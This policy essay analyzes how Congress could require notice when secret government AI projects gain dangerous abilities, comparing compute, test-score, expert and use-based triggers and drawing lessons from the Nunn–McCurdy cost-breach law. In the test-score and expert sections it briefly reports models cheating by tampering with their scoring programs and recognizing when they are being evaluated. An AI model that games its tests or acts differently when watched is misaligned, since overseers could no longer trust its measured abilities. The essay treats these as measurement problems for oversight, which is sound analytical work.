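Suppose the department gave proper notice and the project began on time. In March, the engineer discovers that the latest checkpoint can break into well-defended networks. None of the special access laws requires anyone to report this result to Congress.

The next annual report might not say how the model did on a hacking test either. Section 2426 requires the nuclear security agency to discuss the major milestones "established for the program", which are the planned ones, so legislators might learn only that the staff had scheduled the test. Sections 3348 and 3348a require even less, because only procurement programs have to report milestones. A civilian department could treat the example project as research and report only its costs and a brief description.

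If the project were a Pentagon program, the engineer, who knew most about the result, would need the department's permission to share it with Congress. Under the Pentagon's 2024 policy, contractors may not give special access material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the director of the special access office.

The result could still lead to notice indirectly, but this would depend on how officials chose to protect it rather than on how dangerous it was. If they were alarmed enough to raise the project's classification, they would have to tell the committees 14 days beforehand and give their reasons, which might reveal the new ability. But if they thought the existing secrecy was sufficient, they would not have to report anything.

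The special access laws require notice when a program is created or its secrecy changes, but not when the program achieves something new. This works fairly well for a bomber, whose purpose is fairly clear from the start. But a general-purpose model may gain abilities during training that nobody described in the original notice, and the committees might have raised no objection to the project as it was first described.

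Congress could adapt the 30-day wait by applying it to decisions made within a program. Nobody can give 30 days' notice of a discovery, but the project's staff could wait 30 days after discovering a listed ability in a checkpoint before using it. Congress would have to specify which abilities count and how the staff should measure them.

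## Capability triggers: what to measure

A statute that ties notice to what a model can do has to specify what officials must measure. Drafters can choose among the computing used to train the model, its test scores, experts' judgment that it has a described ability, and changes in how the government uses it. Existing laws and company policies contain examples of each, though most apply to private developers.

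### Training compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions to replace them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

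The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than this has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 52, its developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing before they use it, so this notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

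Neither rule would cover the example project. The American order's reporting rule applied to companies, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that put those models on the European market. Article 2 of the Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Engineers can estimate training compute in advance with a rule of thumb:

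compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶. Compute is the hardest of the four measures to dispute because an inspector can check the figure against the computers' usage records, and officials don't have to agree on what the model can do.

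A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. A program could then use 10²⁵ operations to match an older model trained with 10²⁶, and a trigger set at 10²⁶ would miss it. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would also push more ordinary models over the threshold, so legislators would receive notices about large models with no special abilities.

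Developers also improve models after the main training run, in a stage called post-training. They train the model further on good answers, reward it for solving problems, connect it to software tools or let it reason for longer before it answers. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated that most of the techniques it studied helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The example project's model could therefore learn to break into networks while its total training compute barely changed.

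California's 2025 law on frontier models closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A similar rule would help if a department started from a model someone else had trained, because the department would have to count the earlier compute. But the rule would not count the extra compute a finished model uses when it reasons for longer.

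The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. That works when the Commission regulates companies. If an American statute gave the same power to the Secretary of Energy, who would also have to notify Congress, the secretary could raise the threshold to avoid sending notices. Congress could instead let the secretary lower the threshold but not raise it.

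A single threshold also produces only one notice. If the example project passed 10²⁶ operations in January, the director would notify Congress then, but would not have to report the hacking ability discovered in March. Congress could require another notice each time the total doubled, but a dangerous ability could still appear between doublings.

### Test scores

Tests measure abilities more directly. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports for many leading systems. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task is:

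chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, so a statute would have to specify the success rate.

Suppose Congress required notice when a government model's 50% time horizon reached 16 hours, or about two working days. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much such a trigger would depend on the scoring rules. METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work instead of doing the task. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

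The agency would owe no notice at 11.3 hours but would be well past the trigger at either of the other values. An official who wanted to avoid giving notice could reasonably argue that a model that cheated had not completed the task. A legislator could reply that a model's ability to defeat its own test was a good reason to give notice. The statute would have to settle this in advance, either by choosing one scoring rule or by requiring notice if the model passed the trigger under any of several standard rules.

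A correction can also move a reading back below the trigger. In March 2026, METR published *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, a correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce a reading of 19 hours to 15.2 hours, below the 16-hour trigger. If the agency had not yet sent its notice, it could argue that the model had never reached the trigger. Congress could avoid this by requiring notice of the first reading that reaches the trigger and letting the agency send any correction afterward.

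The 16-hour trigger would also be at the edge of what METR can measure, because METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer distinguish an ordinary improvement from a large one, a problem known as saturation. The statute would then need a new test, and if officials could choose it, they might pick one that their model was less likely to pass. The statute could require an agency to tell legislators promptly whenever it changed its tests or scoring rules, as the Pentagon must when it changes its criteria for special access programs.

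A low score does not always mean that a model lacks an ability. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment measured recognition rather than deliberate underperformance. But a model that can recognize a test could behave differently in one, so a good result would be weaker evidence that the model was safe.

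Staff can also get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too little time. A statute could base the trigger on the highest score anyone in the program obtained, under any setup. An agency that never ran the test would still not have to notify legislators, so a statute with a test-based trigger must also require testing.

### Experts' judgment

A trigger could instead describe a dangerous ability in words and leave experts to decide whether a model has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, did this. A model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

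That description comes close to what the engineer found in March. It also doesn't depend on any one test, so it could stay useful as tests change. But experts would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. If the checkpoint broke into three laboratory networks, the director could say that three was not many, or that a laboratory network was not a real critical system.

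The level of certainty a trigger requires matters as much as its description of the capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model would reach the Critical level. On September 1, it named Astra as its first model at that level. If this had happened in a government program, a statute requiring notice once officials determined that a model had the capability would have led to notice on September 1. Congress would have heard 25 days earlier if the statute required notice once officials could no longer rule the capability out.

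Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help with known weapons without helping enough with new ones to cross the threshold. If Congress had copied CB-2 into a statute, it would have received no notice about a government model with the same test results.

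One remedy would be to require notice whenever a program finishes a formal assessment of a listed ability, whatever the assessors conclude. Legislators would then learn about models that nearly reached the threshold, and could compare the evidence with the assessors' conclusion. But they would also receive more routine notices, many of them about models far below the threshold.

Both companies judged their own models. The example project's director would do the same, and would have incentives to find that the threshold had not been crossed. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risky model. Congress could similarly let an inspector or a group of outside scientists with clearances decide whether the threshold had been crossed, so that the director could not prevent a notice by disagreeing.

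Executive Order 14409 also relies on experts, but keeps the threshold secret. The order, published in the Federal Register, requires the director of the National Security Agency to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency when deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. Agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model".

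Congress could borrow this threshold by requiring notice whenever a government model would meet it. A secret threshold can describe dangerous abilities in detail without telling adversaries which ones the government considers most useful in an attack. The NSA could update it faster than Congress could amend a law. But the agency could raise it just as easily, and legislators would not know what they had enacted unless some of them could see the threshold. It covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help design a biological weapon.

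### Changes in use

A decision to use a model in a new way can matter regardless of the model's test scores. Officials might let staff use a checkpoint inside the program, connect it to a classified network, allow it to select targets or let it run AI experiments. Someone usually has to approve such a change or grant the model access, which leaves a dated record, whereas a new ability can go unnoticed for weeks because nobody has looked for it.

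For the example project, internal use is probably the most important of these changes, since the staff never release a model. As a partial precedent, California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A federal trigger could apply when anyone other than the testers first uses a checkpoint, so that legislators hear about the checkpoint when people in the program begin to rely on it.

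Triggers based on access to weapons need careful definitions. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, normally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and another three-person group to do so before use in operations. A statute could require notice of either approval. But *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) warns that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If an AI system chose every target and an officer pressed a button to confirm each one, the Pentagon might decide that the system was only giving advice. A trigger that applied whenever a model's output was used to select a target would avoid that dispute, though it would cover many more systems.

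A trigger for the automation of AI research is harder to define because the change can happen gradually. A model might write a tenth of a laboratory's code in January and most of it by December, without anyone making a decision that looked important. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures the result instead. One of its tests for the Critical level in self-improvement is whether a model produces a generational advance in a fifth of the time that a similar advance took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Officials could confirm this only after the program had been advancing at that pace for months. A statute could set an earlier trigger, such as the first time a model planned, ran and evaluated a training experiment without a person approving the steps.

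The number of users is easy to count but is a weak indicator of danger. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act, which orders assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems, covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to very few people. A model that broke into foreign networks, for example, might need only a small team of operators.

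A trigger based on use also requires someone to keep monitoring the system after it is first approved. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for an October 2026 report. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The survey can't establish how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. But if the department stopped monitoring a system, it could miss a change in use that should have been reported to legislators.

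The same report found a shortage of people to do this work. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. A statute that relied on complicated tests or expert panels would need to fund them. Otherwise, the agency could say it lacked the staff to find out whether a trigger had been met.

### Notices already in defense law

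Congress has already required several notices about military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Three of them concern Directive 3000.09 and followed a period in which the Pentagon said little about how it applied the directive. After updating the directive in 2023, the Pentagon did not confirm whether any weapon had gone through the required review (DefenseScoop, 2023). A year later, officials were still reluctant to discuss particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2024).

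The earliest notice requirement, in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), covers changes to the policy itself. The secretary of defense must brief the defense committees within 30 days of modifying the directive, covering the change and the reasons for it.

A year later, Congress required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029 (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*). Each report must list the weapons that senior officials approved, exempted from review, were still reviewing or declined to approve, with dates for approvals and exemptions. A list of refusals is unusual and useful, because it can show legislators which weapons parts of the military wanted to build, as well as which were approved.

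The 2026 act added a faster notice for waivers. The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its reviews for an urgent military need. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the secretary to send written notice within 30 days of a waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon or technology and say how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

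This is the closest of the three to a good event trigger. A waiver has a date, which makes compliance easy to check. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the secretary doesn't have to tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They recommend that the secretary report extensions and give regular updates on waivers with no end date.

Section 251 names only Directive 3000.09, while the two later provisions also cover its successors. This difference could matter soon because President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. If officials amended it, they would have to brief the committees, but if they replaced it with a directive under another number, they could argue that they had not modified the old one. An AI statute that refers to a test, threshold or policy by name should also cover whatever replaces it.

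None of the three requires notice when an AI system becomes more capable. If the Pentagon gave an approved drone a much better targeting model, the committees might hear nothing unless the upgrade led to a new review, a waiver or a policy change.

Section 1533 comes closer to testing AI itself. The summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a team that must oversee the assessment of major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress. Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon must also brief the defense committees within 30 days of certain milestones, and they recommend similar briefings in future AI provisions. But these are milestones in the team's work, beginning with its creation, so the committees would hear when the team finished its testing framework but not when a model scored alarmingly high under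 it.

Congress has also shown interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The U.S. Senate's *S2604* (2025), a bill from July 2025, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the 2026 defense act, created a similar body. The new committee must propose policies for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and study how AI may develop. The deputy secretary of defense must report its findings to the defense committees by January 31, 2027, and the steering committee closes at the end of that year.

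As Lawfare notes, the act never defines AGI. That does little harm in a provision about planning, but it would be a serious flaw in a trigger, because an official could deny that any particular system qualified. The provision also doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress if it obtains AGI, or even to announce that the steering committee exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that anyone had set up the committee.

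In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a Pentagon "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition would be too vague as a trigger because it doesn't specify how many domains a system must master or how to test it.

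Other parts of the amendment offer a better basis for triggers. It would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI, emphasizing abilities such as strategic deception and research that produces more powerful AI. The department would also have to define systems whose "critical capabilities" would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them. Congress could require notice whenever a government model first reached a tier or met the second definition.

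The amendment doesn't do so. Its main report would be due 180 days after enactment, followed by another within 180 days and then one each year. If a Pentagon model reached the highest tier just after an annual report, the Armed Services committees might not hear of it for almost a year. This delay could matter because the amendment would also have the Pentagon assess whether to build AGI itself in a central, highly secure project. That project would look much like the example project, but the Defense Department would run it.

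### Requiring notice when any one trigger is met

Since each measure misses some dangerous models, Congress could list several triggers and require notice when a model meets any one of them. The AI Act, for example, applies its stricter rules to a model if it passes the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it for other reasons. Executive Order 14110 also used more than one trigger, pairing its general threshold with a much lower one for biological models.

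The main advantage of requiring notice when a model meets any one of several triggers is that a model goes unreported only if it meets none of them. Suppose three triggers each miss 30% of the models that Congress would want to hear about. If their errors are unrelated, only 2.7% of those models will be missed by all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). A statute that required notice only when a model met all three would catch 34% of them.

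However, the errors will often be related. If a model hides its hacking ability in tests, its scores will be low, and experts who rely on those scores may also conclude that it is safe. Adding a second hacking test would help very little. Measuring compute and use would help more, because neither depends on how the model behaves in tests.

Using more triggers produces more unnecessary notices. If three triggers each have a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model, and their errors are independent, about 27% of harmless models will produce at least one notice. Committee staff who receive many unnecessary notices may stop reading them carefully. Officials would also spend time writing them, and could bury an important result among routine ones. Each added trigger also needs a legal definition, which lawyers can dispute.

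Requiring notice only when a model meets several conditions at once would reduce false alarms, but it would give the agency more ways to avoid notice. A director who expected a high test score could delay internal use or keep training compute just under the limit. A duty to notify doesn't stop the program, so an unnecessary notice mostly wastes the time needed to write and read it. A missed notice could leave legislators unaware of a dangerous model for months. This difference favors broad triggers, provided the statute lets officials combine notices about the same model and put the most serious result first.

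Compute would probably work best for deciding which programs must test their models. A low limit would add little burden, because passing it would lead to tests rather than an immediate notice to Congress. Listed test results, expert findings and changes in use could then trigger the notices. The triggers for expert findings and changes in use should apply regardless of compute, since a program could produce a small but dangerous biological model without reaching the limit.

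Under such a statute, the example project would have to start testing its checkpoints once its training compute passed the limit in January. The hacking result in March would require a notice because it matched a listed ability. If the test had missed the ability, the director would still have to send a notice when staff outside the testing team began to use the checkpoint, but that notice would not mention the hacking. Once the committees had received a notice that the model could break into well-defended networks, a later checkpoint that did so ten times faster would match the same description. To require another notice, the statute would need a trigger that measured improvement from a fixed starting point, as the Nunn–McCurdy law does for the cost of weapons.

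## Baselines and how moving them hides an event

The Nunn–McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the cost of a major weapons program rises by a set percentage over an earlier estimate, called the baseline. This kind of trigger can produce several notices about one program, because costs can keep rising from the same baseline. Officials may be able to weaken it by replacing the baseline with a newer one, a step called rebaselining, after which the earlier rise no longer counts.

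Senator Sam Nunn proposed the first version of the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1981, when the costs of several prominent weapons, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, were growing quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the Senate adopted it 94 to 0. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, still complained that reporting cost growth after the fact was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Congress made the rule permanent in 1982. Its House sponsor, Representative David McCurdy, later explained that it was meant to make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price, given the prospect of a bad reaction from the White House budget office, Congress or the public.

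### Unit cost and the two baselines

The act measures unit cost, which is a program's cost divided by the number of weapons it buys. It uses two versions:

program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) / units

procurement unit cost = procurement / units

A large enough rise in either one is a breach. Since 1994, the Pentagon has had to remove inflation from the comparison.

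The original baseline is the estimate that the Pentagon makes before a program enters full engineering development, or when the program starts if that is later. The current baseline is the estimate in the latest approved revision. The U.S. Code sets separate thresholds for each:

| Kind of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
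| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to send Congress a notice and an updated report on the program. The notice must include 17 elements, among them the reasons for the increase, the names of the managers responsible and the steps they are taking to control costs.

After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must investigate the root cause and end the program unless the secretary certifies that it meets several tests. For example, the program must be essential to national security, its new cost estimate must be reasonable, and it must matter more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it. If the program continues, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval, which allowed it to enter its current phase. Congress made termination the default in 2009. By 2016, the Pentagon had ended two programs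 under that rule, a presidential helicopter and a family of military radios.

### Three rises of 14%

Until 2006, the law compared costs only with the current baseline. Suppose an aircraft has a baseline unit cost of $100 million, and the cost rises by 14% to $114 million. The Pentagon then approves $114 million as the new baseline. Two more rises of 14%, each followed by a new baseline, take the cost to about $130 million and then $148 million. No single rise reaches 15%, so Congress receives no notice of a breach, but the total increase is:

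1.14 × 1.14 × 1.14 − 1 = 0.48, or 48%

With enough new baselines, the cost could grow without limit and never cause a breach.

The original-baseline test detects this program's cost growth, but late. After the second rise, the cost is 29.96% above the original, just under the 30% threshold for a significant breach, so the program crosses that threshold almost as soon as the third rise begins. After the third rise, the cost is 48% above the original, and a further 1.3% increase would take it past the critical threshold.

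Real programs changed their baselines more often than this. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that the Pentagon had rebaselined the F/A-22 fighter 14 times. In its report for 2003, the Pentagon told Congress that the fighter's unit cost had fallen by 0.33% since the latest baseline, set four months earlier. The unit cost had risen by 72% after inflation since the original baseline, set almost 12 years earlier. The Marine Corps' H-1 helicopter program reported that its unit cost had fallen by about 1% over 20 months, although it had doubled in just over seven years.

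The Pentagon did give the cumulative change in another part of the same reports, but the figure included inflation, so a reader could not easily tell how much of the increase was real. Rebaselining also has a legitimate use. GAO accepted that managers need a new baseline when a program can no longer meet its old goals, because they learn little from comparing its progress with an impossible plan.

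Congress also had no right to be told promptly about a new baseline. The Pentagon approved one for the DD(X) destroyer in April 2002 but did not report it to Congress until April 2003, after legislators had passed that year's defense budget.

### What the 2006 change caught

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006 added the original-baseline test and allowed the Pentagon to replace an original baseline only after a critical breach. Officials could still set a higher baseline, but by then Congress would know about the cost growth.

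According to the Pentagon, 11 programs that had not been in breach under the old rule immediately had significant breaches under the new one. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first to use the new test, and 13 of them were against the original baseline. The new comparison revealed cost growth that had built up over years, not a sudden increase.

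The change would have revealed more without an exception for programs already under way. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2010), in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth of Defense Acquisition Projects*, report that costs had grown enough to breach a threshold in 40 of the 85 major programs. In 25 of these, costs had risen more than 50% above the original baseline. The act was supposed to prevent programs from starting afresh with new baselines, but it let the Pentagon treat these programs' current baselines on January 6, 2006 as their original ones, so the Pentagon did not report the 25 programs with the worst growth as breaches.

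A year later, Congress also specified that the original baseline should be the estimate made before a program enters full development. The committee report reproduced in Wifcon's *Original Baseline Estimate for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* explains that estimates from this stage are more realistic and have had an independent review. A guess from a program's first weeks might be so poor that growth measured against it would mean little.

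### Changing the number without changing the baseline

Fixing the baseline doesn't stop managers from changing what they compare with it. In 2008, the manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter program said that it had cut a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach", according to a single press report cited by the Congressional Research Service. Cutting an order usually raises unit cost, because the program spreads its development costs over fewer weapons. The cut could have helped only if the canceled helicopters cost more than the program's average.

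The same arithmetic can also produce a misleading breach. The Pentagon cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a significant breach. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, moved the program to a lower category, which exempted it from the act. The defense act for fiscal year 2012 relaxed one consequence of a critical breach, the loss of milestone approval, for programs whose unit costs rose mainly because of a change in quantity unrelated to poor performance.

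Before the 2006 change, the Pentagon made a broader allowance of its own. From 1995, it excluded cost increases that it attributed to smaller orders or added capabilities. The Comanche helicopter's unit cost rose by about 62% in 27 months, but after these adjustments the Pentagon reported an increase below the 25% threshold for certification. GAO found that without such adjustments, 19 programs would have passed that threshold between 2001 and 2003, instead of 10. Some of the adjustments may have been fair, but in most cases the Pentagon did not show them to Congress, so legislators could not judge for themselves.

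An average can also hide growth. By 2016, the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by about 23% and 24% since the 2008 budget. The program as a whole had not breached a threshold, because the average included other ships the Navy planned to buy. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could treat each carrier as a separate subprogram.

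### Fewer breaches after 2009

GAO counted 74 breaches from 1997 to 2009, about 5.7 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 24 in the ten years beginning in 2012, or 2.4 a year. The earlier average includes 27 breaches in 2005 and 2006, when the new test revealed cost growth from earlier years. Without those two years, the average would be about 4.3 a year, so the later decline still looks real, though smaller.

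The Nunn–McCurdy Act has a better record of informing Congress than of controlling costs, and it is unclear how much it contributed to the improvement in costs. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible causes, including tighter budgets, fewer new programs, better cost estimates and the cancellation of troubled programs, and it found that few analysts attributed the improvement to the act. Gansler and colleagues found one published article on the original act's effect, which credited it with a 15% reduction in procurement overruns from 1982 to 1986 but no effect on research and development overruns. Most other studies of Pentagon reforms found no lasting improvement.

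Some analysts want Congress to hear sooner, when a program's internal cost reports first point to a breach. The Pentagon replied that early indications can be premature, because even when a program manager has good reason to expect a breach, senior officials can still cut costs or reduce the program's scope before the growth becomes final. In its view, early notice could deprive it of the chance to fix the problem. This objection has some merit for cost forecasts, but the AH-1Z shows that Congress may also need to know about attempts to avoid a breach.

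The Sentinel missile shows that a critical breach can now force a serious review without ending a program or settling what it will cost. Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, and its breach came in January 2024. The Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development, along with the associated baselines, and ordered a restructuring, which GAO saw as a chance to correct earlier design mistakes. In February 2026, Military Times reported that the estimated cost was at least $141 billion and that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force was still working toward a new approval.

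### Which programs the act covers

The act applies only to "major defense acquisition programs", which excludes any program the secretary of defense considers "highly sensitive" and classified. A secret frontier model could therefore go far over budget without a Nunn–McCurdy notice. In December 2024, the U.S. Congress partly closed this gap by telling the Pentagon to issue guidance on secret programs that would otherwise count as major and have entered full development. The guidance must require cost-growth reports on these programs to the defense committees. The same percentages apply, and a critical breach leads to the same review.

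Intelligence agencies have had a similar rule since the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010. Its thresholds are 15% and 25% growth in a system's total cost, instead of its unit cost. The text published by Counsel Stack measures critical growth against the system's "current Baseline Estimate". How well the rule works depends on how freely officials can revise that estimate.

The 2026 defense act left the percentages unchanged, but Section 1804 raised the size at which a program counts as major. Holland & Knight (2025) expects fewer programs to face strict requirements as a result. According to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a program now qualifies if it will need more than $1 billion for research and development or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. The old limits were about $525 million and $3.1 billion in 2020 dollars. The secretary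 can still designate a smaller program as major.

The 2026 act also excluded programs that use a special acquisition process for software and related hardware. If the Pentagon bought or built a frontier model through that process, the act would not require a notice no matter how much the cost grew. The thresholds had not changed by July 2026, when CustomsMobile's copy of the section listed no amendment after 2021.

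### A fixed model and a fixed test

A trigger based on a model's improvement would have the same weakness as one based on cost growth. Suppose the example project's March checkpoint takes 50 hours to break into a test network. Congress requires a notice whenever a new checkpoint does it in half the time of the last reported one, or less. The director lists every checkpoint in a routine quarterly report, so each becomes the baseline for the next. Each new checkpoint takes 40% less time than the one before:

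| Checkpoint | Hours to break in | Reduction from the last reported checkpoint | Reduction from the March checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | | |
| First after March | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 18 | 40% | 64% |
| Third | 10.8 | 40% | 78% |
| Fourth | 6.5 | 40% | 87% |
| Fifth | 3.9 | 40% | 92% |

The fifth checkpoint is almost 13 times as fast as the March one, but none of the checkpoints requires a notice. The quarterly reports might include every figure in the table's second column without any indication that the total change was large, so a busy committee could miss it.

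Congress could avoid this by also comparing each checkpoint with the March one and requiring notice each time the break-in time fell to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the March time. The second, third and fifth checkpoints would then require notices, which would not be a heavy burden for a nearly thirteenfold improvement. A smaller threshold for improvement over the previous checkpoint, such as 30%, would also warn of sudden jumps. Nunn–McCurdy similarly uses 15% for the current baseline and 30% for the original.

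The comparison also needs a fixed version of the test. If the staff moved to a better-defended network, the next checkpoint might take 40 hours, and the project would seem to have lost most of its progress. But the old test would eventually become saturated, so they would have to replace it at some point. When they did, they could run the same checkpoint on both networks. If it took 4 hours on the old network and 40 on the new one, a later checkpoint that took 20 hours on the new network would count as taking 2 hours on the old one, about 25 times as fast as the March model. This assumes that the two networks rank models in roughly the same way, which they may not. If the staff kept the March model's weights, an inspector could check by running it on the new network.

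Officials could also explain an improvement away, as the Pentagon did with the Comanche. They might say a checkpoint was faster only because staff had given it better tools, and exclude that gain from the comparison. A statute should count the whole improvement and let officials explain its causes in the notice. It should also require a separate comparison for each listed ability, since an average over many tests could hide a large gain in hacking, as the carrier program's average hid the growth in its first two ships.

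The Pentagon's argument about premature warnings is weaker for capability milestones. Managers can sometimes bring a forecast cost back down before they spend the money, but when a checkpoint breaks into a network during a test, the result is an observation, not a forecast. The result might be wrong, for example if someone left the network's defenses off. Repeating the test would usually show whether it was, and a statute could allow a few days for that.

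Congress might pass the statute after the project had begun. If the statute copied the 2006 exception for existing programs, the latest checkpoint would be treated as the original model, and the comparison would exclude everything the project had achieved by then. Congress could instead require the project to use the earliest checkpoint it still had, and forbid it to delete that checkpoint while the bill was pending or afterward.

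## Exclusions in the definitions

An agency can also leave an event unreported if the statute's definitions exclude it from the duty to notify. Suppose a law required notice when a government "AI system" broke into a well-defended network, but defined "AI system" to exclude research prototypes. The example project's director could classify the March checkpoint as a prototype and tell no one in Congress without breaking the law.

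An exclusion usually leaves less evidence than a waiver for a special access program, which requires a formal determination by the secretary of defense. An official who relies on an exclusion may not have to write anything down, because the official believes no duty arose. An inspector who compared the test logs with the notices might find a gap, but the agency could answer that it owed no notice.

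### Covert action and the military exclusion

Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins.

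The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence, security and administrative work. It also excludes traditional law enforcement by American agencies and routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad. The exclusion most relevant to secret military programs covers "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities".

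The statute doesn't define a traditional military activity. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text in 1991 explained what they meant in a conference report, which the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hosts online. They set three tests:

- Military personnel must carry out the activity under the direction and control of an American military commander.
- The activity must precede and relate to hostilities that involve American forces. The hostilities must be under way or "anticipated", which means that the president or the secretary of defense has approved the activity and operational planning for hostilities.
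- The American role in the overall operation must be apparent, or the government must plan to acknowledge it.

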